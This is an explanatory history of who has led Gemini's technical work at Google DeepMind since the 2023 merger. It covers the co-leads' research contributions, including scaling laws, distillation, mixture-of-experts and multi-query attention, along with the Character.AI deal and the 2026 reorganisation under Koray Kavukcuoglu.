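# Who has led the technical work on Gemini at Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

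## Why did Google merge Brain and DeepMind to build Gemini?

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's family of large AI models that work with text, images, audio and video. Google formed the lab in April 2023 by merging Google Brain, in California, with DeepMind, in London. The two had been rivals within the company, each training its own language models. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals led the technical work on Gemini from the start, and Noam Shazeer joined them as a third co-lead in 2024. All three left Google between June and August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who worked at DeepMind before the merger, now runs the lab.

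### Two labs in one company

Google Brain was Google's in-house team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and helped build its search engine, co-founded Brain in 2011, according to *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* (Goldman, 2024). The team was part of Google Research and ran many projects at once. Some paid for themselves directly. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* gives the example of research on optimizers, which cut the computing cost of reaching a given performance. Other projects were closer to academic research. Brain's best-known result was the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's large language models.

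Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million (The Next Web, 2023). It had 55 or 60 people when Dean visited during the acquisition talks. After a day of presentations, he asked to see the code, and Kavukcuoglu, who reviewed nearly all of it, walked him through the files. DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* that people inside Google nonetheless tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might never reach a product. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had kept DeepMind's accounts among its "Other Bets" and did not say until February 2023 that it would move them into corporate costs.

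### What a divided chip budget costs

A large language model is first pretrained. Engineers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each next token by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The loss is its average prediction error. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Scaling means improving models by increasing computation, data and model size. Google runs most of this computation on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for training and running AI models. It has a limited number of TPUs at any time, and a big pretraining run can occupy thousands of them.

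DeepMind itself measured what extra computation buys. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with Vinyals as one of the paper's authors, and fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters after D tokens of text:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed number of chips running for a fixed time, a larger model must train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways and found each time that N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the computation.

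They then tested the rule by training a model to compare with Gopher, DeepMind's earlier language model, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of computation but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

If two teams share Chinchilla's compute budget equally, each can train a model about 0.71 times the size (the square root of one half) on about 0.71 times the data, or some 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The company gets two models, both weaker than the one it could have had. Half the chips does not mean half the ability, because both shrinking terms in the formula fall slowly, so the formula alone makes a reasonable but not overwhelming case for pooling. But splitting the budget also duplicates much of the remaining work. Hoffmann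 and colleagues point out that a lab can usually train a model of this size only once, so it is critical to choose the settings well beforehand. Each team therefore needs its own trial runs, as well as its own data preparation and post-training.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers no longer follow it as a general law, and many now train small models on far more text because small models cost less to run. This changes how a team should use its chips, but it gives no reason to divide them.

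### Rival models, and then ChatGPT

Google was dividing its resources among several projects. At Brain, Dean helped steer Pathways, PaLM and PaLM 2. Pathways began partly as an idea for one very large model that could handle many tasks and kinds of data, using only some of its parts for each. It was also software. *Pathways* (2022) describes a system that spreads a single job over thousands of chips and that kept 2,048 TPUs almost fully busy in tests. PaLM was Brain's large language model, and PaLM 2 was its successor.

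DeepMind had meanwhile presented Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), whose authors include Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Vinyals, and followed it with Chinchilla. According to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), it also built Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model that connected a language model to a vision model. The two labs were making the same kind of progress. Chinchilla improved on Gopher by getting more from the same computation, and Google's abstract for the PaLM 2 report, reproduced in *PaperGuide* (2026), describes that model as more compute-efficient than PaLM.

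Brain was also divided internally. David Luan, who had run engineering at OpenAI before leading Google's language-model work and co-leading Brain, described an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace" in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Each researcher had credits to spend on chips, at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Luan thinks OpenAI built GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, first because it concentrated its resources while Google did not. His past at OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but Dean said he would "somewhat agree" when a podcast host put the argument to him in February 2026.

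Vinyals recalls that in Brain's early years, when a project ran out of processors, Dean would open an internal site, change a number and double the team's capacity. Dean remarked that exponential growth put an end to that.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, building on the transformer that Brain had invented. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine, according to The Next Web. The launch "jolted Google", in the words of Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin worked to motivate the staff. Alba and Love mention employees who felt demoralised and said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

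The official explanation was blander. Google published two notes to staff on the day of the merger. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote in *Google DeepMind* (2023) that progress was now "faster than ever before", and Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, called for greater speed, stronger collaboration and simpler decisions. Neither mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI, but the merger came five months after ChatGPT's release, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. Still, the fragmentation predated ChatGPT, and a panicked company could have given both labs more chips instead of merging them.

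### Dean's memo

In a joint interview with Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu in May 2026, Dean explained why Google chose a single project. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Dean recalled writing in a half-page memo that it was silly for Google to go on as it was. He thought the company was scattering its best ideas and its computing power across research teams that were not really collaborating, and that a very powerful model would need both in one place.

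The others defended the decision for slightly different reasons. Vinyals said Google's products already used many separate machine-learning models, and a single model stronger than the average of these would be a big improvement for all the products. Kavukcuoglu said that ten years earlier, when AI research was more academic, freedom to explore had mattered more than how a lab organised its teams, but that large models now needed many people working with a single focus. Shazeer, who joined the project only in 2024, preferred one unified team to "five small, fragmented ones".

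Dean acknowledged that the merger combined large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, which he called "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought the lab had managed it well. He did not dwell on another possible drawback, which is that a single team is more likely to share the same mistake. Chinchilla is a fair example of what an independent group can find. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the field had been making its models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gemini's way of working, as Dean described it, partly addresses this concern. Many people run small experiments and present the results, and the project combines the promising ones. This preserves a variety of approaches in the small experiments, but not in the big training run.

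This account is a participant's recollection, three years after the event, and his was the argument that won. The memo was still unpublished when he spoke, though he said that they should probably release it somewhere. His accounts of its length and wording differ. In February 2026 he had told Latent Space that it was one page, and he used the word "stupid" rather than "silly". He has been more consistent about the substance. In that earlier interview he listed the competing efforts as language models in Brain, multimodal models elsewhere in Brain and Google Research, and Chinchilla and Flamingo at DeepMind. By July 2024, Goldman reported, he was already saying that the merger let Google pool its computing power for one large effort.

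Dean says the memo worked, but it is less clear how much it influenced Pichai. Hassabis told staff in April 2023 that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, had spent recent months coordinating their efforts, which sounds more like a joint decision. Vinyals dates the start of Gemini to early 2023, so the joint project may well have begun before the joint lab existed.

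### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai made Hassabis chief executive of Google DeepMind, to lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai. He was also to lead the company's most critical technical projects in AI, the first of which was "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, which worked on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate.

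Kavukcuoglu was in charge of research under Hassabis. Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Brain, joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the lab's progress and direction. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, were to choose its members over the following days. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product.

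These appointments split the authority over Gemini. Dean headed the project and reported to Pichai, while the lab's researchers reported to Hassabis, in many cases through Kavukcuoglu. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams. He therefore led the company's most important model without managing the people who would build it. Pichai wrote that Dean would work "alongside Demis" to set research direction, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained who would decide if Dean and Hassabis disagreed. Vinyals does not appear in either note, but by May 2024 Google was describing him and Dean as Gemini's technical co-leads.

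The name Gemini does not appear in the notes either. An early placeholder was "Titan", after Saturn's largest moon, according to Google (2024). Dean was not fond of it, but it made him think about space, and he proposed "Gemini" in a comment on a shared document. The word is Latin for "twins", by which Dean meant the two labs. The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name* identifies the twins more specifically as the Brain team behind PaLM and the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla. The name also recalls NASA's Project Gemini, whose two-person spaceflights prepared the way for the Apollo moon landings. Vinyals liked that connection because training a large language model felt to him like launching a rocket. Google first mentioned Gemini in public at its developer conference in May 2023, while the first model was still in training, and released Gemini 1.0 that December in three sizes: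 Ultra, Pro and Nano.

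## What did Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer contribute as Gemini's co-leads?

The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, lists Dean and Vinyals as "Overall Technical Leads (equal contribution)", responsible for the technical direction of the whole project. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were program leads, responsible for its organisation. Another 36 people led sub-teams for text, vision, data, safety and other areas. The three co-leads for text included people from both Google Brain and DeepMind: Rohan Anil, first author of the PaLM 2 report, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper.

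Technical and organisational leadership may have been less distinct in practice. An August 2023 press report, quoted in *Google DeepMind Gemini*, described Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu as being in charge of Gemini alongside Dean.

Shazeer is missing from the 2023 list because he was then running a start-up, Character.AI. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists him, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as contributors without titles. The evidence for his title comes instead from a February 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, which introduces the pair as "Two of Gemini's co-leads".

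### How they divided the work

In the joint interview of May 2026, a few weeks before the first of the three left, Kavukcuoglu said that Dean focused on hardware and Shazeer on models. Vinyals had also worked on models, he said, but was now "going very deep into agents", systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Kavukcuoglu himself looked after Gemini's overall direction, its place in Google's products and its efficiency. Dean added that he was spending much of his time on future chips for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

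The speaker labels in The Transcript Desk's edited version are not fully reliable, since the same joke about having twins is attributed to Vinyals in one place and Shazeer in another. But the speaker who describes the division of work names the other three before describing his own role, so he is almost certainly Kavukcuoglu.

Google has not published who made which decisions, who approved the big training runs or how the co-leads settled disputes. Kavukcuoglu could not recall any significant conflict among them, though he was answering a Google DeepMind colleague on a company programme. The technical reports are more useful because they cite the research behind Gemini, much of it by the co-leads. Most of that research is older than Gemini, so it shows what they brought to the project better than what they did as its leads.

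Dean's contribution is clearest in the infrastructure, where he co-wrote the paper on the Pathways software. Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in several data centres, and Pathways and the JAX programming library allowed a single program to direct the whole run. Hardware fails constantly at this scale, so for Gemini 1.0 the engineers kept spare copies of the model in the memory of other machines and restarted from those. This raised the share of time spent on useful new training steps from 85% to 97% in the largest job.

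By the time Gemini 2.5 was trained, hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour. The system dropped the failed group of chips and continued with the rest, losing tens of seconds each time instead of ten minutes or more. The paper *Gemini 2.5* attributes the method's relative simplicity to Pathways's single-controller design.

Vinyals contributed to the choice of model size through the Chinchilla paper. The Gemini team followed the paper's method to decide how many tokens to train the largest Gemini 1.0 models on, and trained the smaller ones on far more text than that method gives.

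### Distillation

Vinyals joined Google Brain around 2012, straight from his doctorate, and later moved to DeepMind. In one of his first projects, he worked with Dean, who wrote the C++ code while Vinyals watched. The result was distillation, a method of training a smaller model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. Their 2015 paper with Hinton, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea.

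A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit for answer i, q_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a large model is given a photograph of a BMW and assigns "BMW" a logit of 5, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At temperature 3 they are 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. The order is the same, but the wrong answers are now probable enough to influence training. Their probabilities are worth learning from because they show that the large model treats a BMW as more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which an ordinary label of "BMW" doesn't show.

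Engineers first run a trained large model, the teacher, on a set of examples at a high temperature and record the probabilities it produces, called soft targets. They then train a small model, the student, to match these at the same temperature. If the correct answers are available, they also train the student to predict them at temperature 1, giving this second objective a lower weight. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

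The student learns by reducing the cross-entropy C, a measure of how badly its probabilities q match the teacher's probabilities p. The derivative with respect to each of the student's logits is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

A student that starts with equal logits gives each answer a probability of one third. The ordinary label pushes "garbage truck" and "carrot" down equally hard. The soft targets at temperature 3 push "carrot" down about 1.6 times as hard as "garbage truck", so the student starts to learn the similarities between answers that the teacher has learned. A high temperature also narrows the gaps between q and p, so the whole derivative shrinks roughly as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore multiplied the soft-target part by T² to keep the two objectives in balance.

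They first tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made it too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

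They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one. The distilled model classified 60.8% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single model trained normally.

In May 2026, Vinyals recalled a different experiment. He said the team had trained 50 models on 300 million images, each specializing in a group of categories such as cars or wild animals, and distilled them into a single model that was more accurate than any trained on the raw data alone. Dean had given the same two figures in an interview with Latent Space, according to *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a summary of the interview.

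The paper describes an experiment with 61 specialist models and 100 million images. The specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% when they worked alongside a general model, but the authors wrote that they had "not yet shown" that they could distill them back into one network. They did successfully distill an ensemble of ten speech models. Vinyals may have conflated the two experiments or been describing later work. Google later built a 300-million-image version of the same dataset, which could explain one of the numbers.

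Google used distillation in Gemini from the first release. *Gemini* reports that both versions of Nano, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, were distilled from larger Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* reports the use of distillation for Flash, the smaller and cheaper line that Google sold alongside Pro before Gemini 4, and for any models smaller than Flash.

A language model's possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. If there are 100,000 of them, storing all the teacher's probabilities takes 100,000 numbers for each token of training text. The Gemini team stored only a limited number, k, for each token. That still multiplied the storage by k, but they judged the improvement in the small models to be worth the extra storage.

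Vinyals told the interviewer that he had not expected distillation to keep working for so long. He said that, depending on the version, each new Flash model outperformed the previous generation's Pro. He added that the method had become simpler, using one very good teacher instead of an ensemble, with only modest changes to the original recipe. Dean interrupted with "Don't tell!", and the details remain private.

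Distillation probably explains only part of this pattern. Each new Flash model is distilled from a new teacher model, so it also benefits from any better data and training methods used for that teacher. Gemini 2.5 Flash could also reason at length before answering, which Gemini 1.5 Pro could not, and that extra computation helps models of any size. Distillation does explain how the smaller Flash models improved almost as much as the larger Pro models. On LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than 1.5 Pro, and 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than 1.5 Flash.

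### Sparse mixture-of-experts

Distillation reduces the computation a model needs by making it smaller, while a sparse mixture-of-experts keeps the model large but uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each input. The idea of combining experts dates from the early 1990s. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues noted that such models were hard to train on many machines at once, and that people therefore rarely used them on the huge datasets where they might help most. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues including Hinton and Dean, presented a solution.

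A hypothetical model with 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each, plus 4 billion parameters that every token uses, has 68 billion parameters in total. If each token goes to two experts, only 6 billion are active at a time. Doubling the number of experts would add 64 billion parameters but hardly any computation per token. Using only a few experts per token saves computation but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters.

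A small gating network G chooses the experts. For an input x, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The gating network scores all n experts, adds some random noise, keeps the k highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights. If experts 5 and 41 win with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 times that of expert 5 plus 0.3 times that of expert 41, and the other 62 do no work. The gating network and the experts learn together.

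In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that gets more inputs early in training tends to improve faster, so the gating network selects it even more often and most of the others go largely unused. To counter this, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the experts' total gating weights become more unequal, and a second penalty to even out the number of examples each expert receives.

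The other problem is that chips work efficiently only on large batches. If a machine processes 1,024 tokens and sends each to two of 64 experts, each expert gets only 32 on average. The solution was to keep one copy of each expert and send it the relevant tokens from all the machines at once.

The tests came before the transformer and used an older type of language model. With about the same amount of computation, a version with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24% lower than one with four experts that were always active. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The best published model at the time had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the data. The high-capacity mixture-of-experts model that used the least computation reached 34.1 with about 6% as much. The largest model in the paper had 137 billion parameters, and the goal was already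 a trillion.

*Gemini 2.5* describes its models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers and cites eight papers on the technique. Shazeer co-wrote three of them, and Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu co-wrote a fourth at DeepMind, so the technique had support in both labs. Google had already announced a mixture-of-experts model, Gemini 1.5, in February 2024, six months before Shazeer returned.

### Multi-query attention

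Shazeer also co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others, and later fixed one of the design's practical weaknesses. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token, it stores a "key", which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. When the model writes an answer, it must reload all the keys and values from memory for every new token, and the chip can spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

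In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) let all the heads share one set of keys and values, while each head kept its own "queries", which are matched against the keys. With eight heads, this cuts the stored data to an eighth. In a translation test on Google's TPUs, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Quality barely changed, with the standard translation score falling from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development data and rising from 28.4 to 28.5 on the final test, which used a more thorough search for the best translation. *Gemini* lists this method, called multi-query attention, as an example of the efficient attention methods in the first Gemini models, which Google built while Shazeer was working elsewhere.

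### The Character.AI deal

Shazeer first joined Google in 2000, after Dean persuaded him by phone to accept the company's offer. They shared an office for about three and a half years, and Shazeer's starter project was largely Google Search's "Did you mean?" spelling correction. He left in 2021 with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had worked on. They founded Character.AI, where users chat with AI versions of fictional and real characters.

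In August 2024, Character.AI announced the deal that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back to Google. It said Google would get a non-exclusive licence to its existing language-model technology, Character.AI would receive new funding, and the two men would join Google with some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed, and the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Google confirmed that Shazeer and a small number of colleagues were joining Google DeepMind. *Gemini 2.5* lists De Freitas as a contributor.

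The companies did not announce a price. The $2.7 billion figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in September 2024 that people at Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for paying it. The Information had reported in August that he would become Gemini's third technical co-lead. Google did not need a licence for his best-known ideas, the mixture-of-experts layer and multi-query attention, because he had developed them while working there, so if the Journal's account is right, it paid mostly for his future work.

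Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired people from the company without buying it. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to any action. Google responded that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

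After its founders left, Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and on 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The things it could sell included users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

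In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, a little more than 1% of what Google had reportedly paid for the licence and the people. The sale still needs a court's approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and users' data will move to the new owner, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

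## How did control of Gemini pass to Koray Kavukcuoglu?

On 5 August 2026, Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, including the development of Gemini. He had already been overseeing the models for more than a year. Hassabis had gradually stopped managing them, Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, and Dean and Vinyals left Google on the day of the announcement.

### Kavukcuoglu's posts

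Kavukcuoglu was an aerospace engineer before he earned a doctorate in computer science and worked under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at New York University. He joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012 and founded its deep learning team (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). The team built DQN (Deep Q-Network), which learned to play Atari games by trial and error from the pixels on the screen, and WaveNet, which generated realistic speech by predicting a sound wave one tiny step at a time.

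Kavukcuoglu rose to vice president of research, and after the April 2023 merger he ran research at the combined lab under Hassabis. He then became chief technology officer, still reporting to Hassabis. Google's official biography, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, gives no date for the promotion, but he had the title by June 2025. According to the biography, he has led the development of the lab's generative models in that role.

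On 11 June 2025, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second job as Google's chief AI architect, with the rank of senior vice president. Babu and Cai (2025) reported in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* that he now answered to Pichai for getting Gemini into Google's products and to Hassabis for his work as chief technology officer. He also agreed to move from London to California. He was already doing much of the new job. Albergotti reported that he had spent recent months with Google's product leaders, looking for uses for the models and telling those leaders which abilities to expect next so they could plan.

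Kavukcuoglu also had influence over staffing and chips. The Information's *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere*, a mid-2025 profile based on interviews with nine current and former colleagues, describes him as the person Brin messaged to get chips for a team, have a researcher hired or have an employee moved.

Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and kept the architect's post. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the two memos that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Kavukcuoglu now reports only to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He was to advise Kavukcuoglu but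 have few people reporting to him.

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions. In 2023, Google had left it unclear who would decide if the head of the Gemini project and the head of the lab disagreed, but Kavukcuoglu now held both jobs.

### Power moved before the titles

Reuters gives the most detailed account of how this happened. It interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development and, for most of its claims, said how many anonymous sources it had.

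| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Hassabis reduced his part in managing Gemini soon after getting it started in 2023, and left it to deputies | 2 |
| Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before his promotion | 5 |
| After June 2025 he became the central figure shaping Gemini, while some other leaders at the lab lost influence | 4 |
| Brin backed him | 1 |
| Even before he moved to California, he was the lab's main contact with Google Cloud, in place of Hassabis | 1 |

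These counts overlap, so they do not add up to 13 independent sources. The claim with five sources is the best supported, and Hassabis came close to confirming it when he told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (2026) also reported that Kavukcuoglu had really been running the lab day to day.

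It is harder to say when Hassabis withdrew. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that the handover had been at least a year in the making, that nobody had forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Their account leaves room for an earlier start. However, Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes a competing account in which Hassabis demanded and got more control after an image-generation failure in 2024. He may have gained formal authority over more of Google's AI work while doing less of the daily management. The claim that he stepped back soon after 2023 rests on two people and is less certain than the rest of the story.

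Only one source told Reuters directly that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, though the earlier profile makes it easy to believe. Brin no longer holds an executive title, but he has informally influenced how the lab trains its models. In April 2026 he urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster, according to one person. Reuters also reported, citing a single source, that he used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement.

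A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" but that Hassabis never seemed to walk around the Gemini area (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

### A brief lead, then missed dates

Google had the strongest model in the world when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, confirmed to Nolan that his firm had ranked Gemini 3 first. OpenAI declared a "code red", as Google had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, soon released stronger models.

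Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in total, and Google still had not released the model when it announced the reorganisation. Two people told Reuters that the company had delayed the model for two months after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in coding and other areas.

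Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the best on coding, which was where most of the industry's computing power was going. Coding ability had also become important to people who never write a program. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the same technology as the company's coding tool to organise files and draft documents. Google's strongest released model in early August, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability.

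Google's business was in better shape than its models. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Alphabet's revenue in the latest quarter was up 24%. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, because it also owned the chips, the data centres and the products. But spending had turned Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004.

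Three engineers at the lab blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them told Nolan that the mistake went back to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The engineer said that months pass before a company notices such a mistake, and then "it also becomes political".

Two of Reuters' sources said that coding and other areas that later proved critical had received too little computing capacity, because capacity was short and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Four blamed Google's bureaucracy for slowing its releases. Some people at the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason for the delay (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). One of Nolan's engineers described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and seeing colleagues burn out.

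These explanations fit together. If chips are scarce, giving more to coding means taking them from another project, and each project has a leader who can object. The 2023 merger had pooled the two labs' chips, as Dean wanted, but people still had to agree on how to use them.

A Google spokesperson accepted part of the criticism, telling Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, that its teams were working on both, and that it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google did not comment on Reuters' claims about bureaucracy and quarrelling leaders, but Pichai had told analysts in July that it would keep building infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs. Google also denied that the change of leadership was related to Gemini's results. According to InternetUA's summary of a Guardian report, a representative said Hassabis had been considering the move for a long time.

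The dates partly support Google's account. If Reuters' five sources are right, Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing the models by the summer of 2025, when coding reportedly lost out, and still was when Gemini 3 took the lead that November. He therefore bears some responsibility for both. It seems unlikely that Google was punishing poor results, because it promoted the person who was already running Gemini.

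Commercial reasons probably mattered more. Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) that senior people in Google Cloud welcomed the appointment and expected it to make Gemini more product-oriented, according to one source. One source told Reuters that they also hoped it would ease their disputes with the lab over TPUs.

### Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals leave

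Shazeer left first, joining OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the Character.AI deal brought him back to Google. In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving because they were frustrated at being behind, and others because they hoped to get rich by joining a lab before it went public. A few researchers resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

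Dean and Vinyals left on 5 August to found Discovery Loop with Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's infrastructure with Dean. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026) found all four names on the start-up's website, but Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat. Google's 2023 merger notes, from the start of Vinyals's time as co-lead, had not mentioned him either.

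Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It plans to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, reading the results and trying again, and to run thousands of these cycles in parallel. It will start with machine learning research and use the results to improve its own systems. Vinyals himself said that current models are not very good at coming up with new ideas to try, which is a weakness in the plan.

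Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the first funding round. Alphabet also invested, and Google agreed to supply the company's computing power for the first year. The founders did not disclose how much they raised. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean told The New York Times that, outside a public company, they could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests.

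A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). They may well have had separate causes, since the four founders had come up with the idea for Discovery Loop only weeks earlier, while Pichai and Hassabis had been discussing a new role for much longer. Pichai still chose to announce both in the same memo. Most staff learned of the changes as they became public, and Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day.

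Google also denied having trouble keeping people. It told The Guardian that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That may be true, but an overall rate counts a co-lead the same as any other employee, and Google lost all three co-leads within about two months.

The departures' effect on Gemini is less clear. Albergotti noted that Dean had few direct reports and did not run a major division. The Information also reported talk inside Google that he had become less central to the project. But three people told Reuters that some staff under the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those teams.

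### London and California

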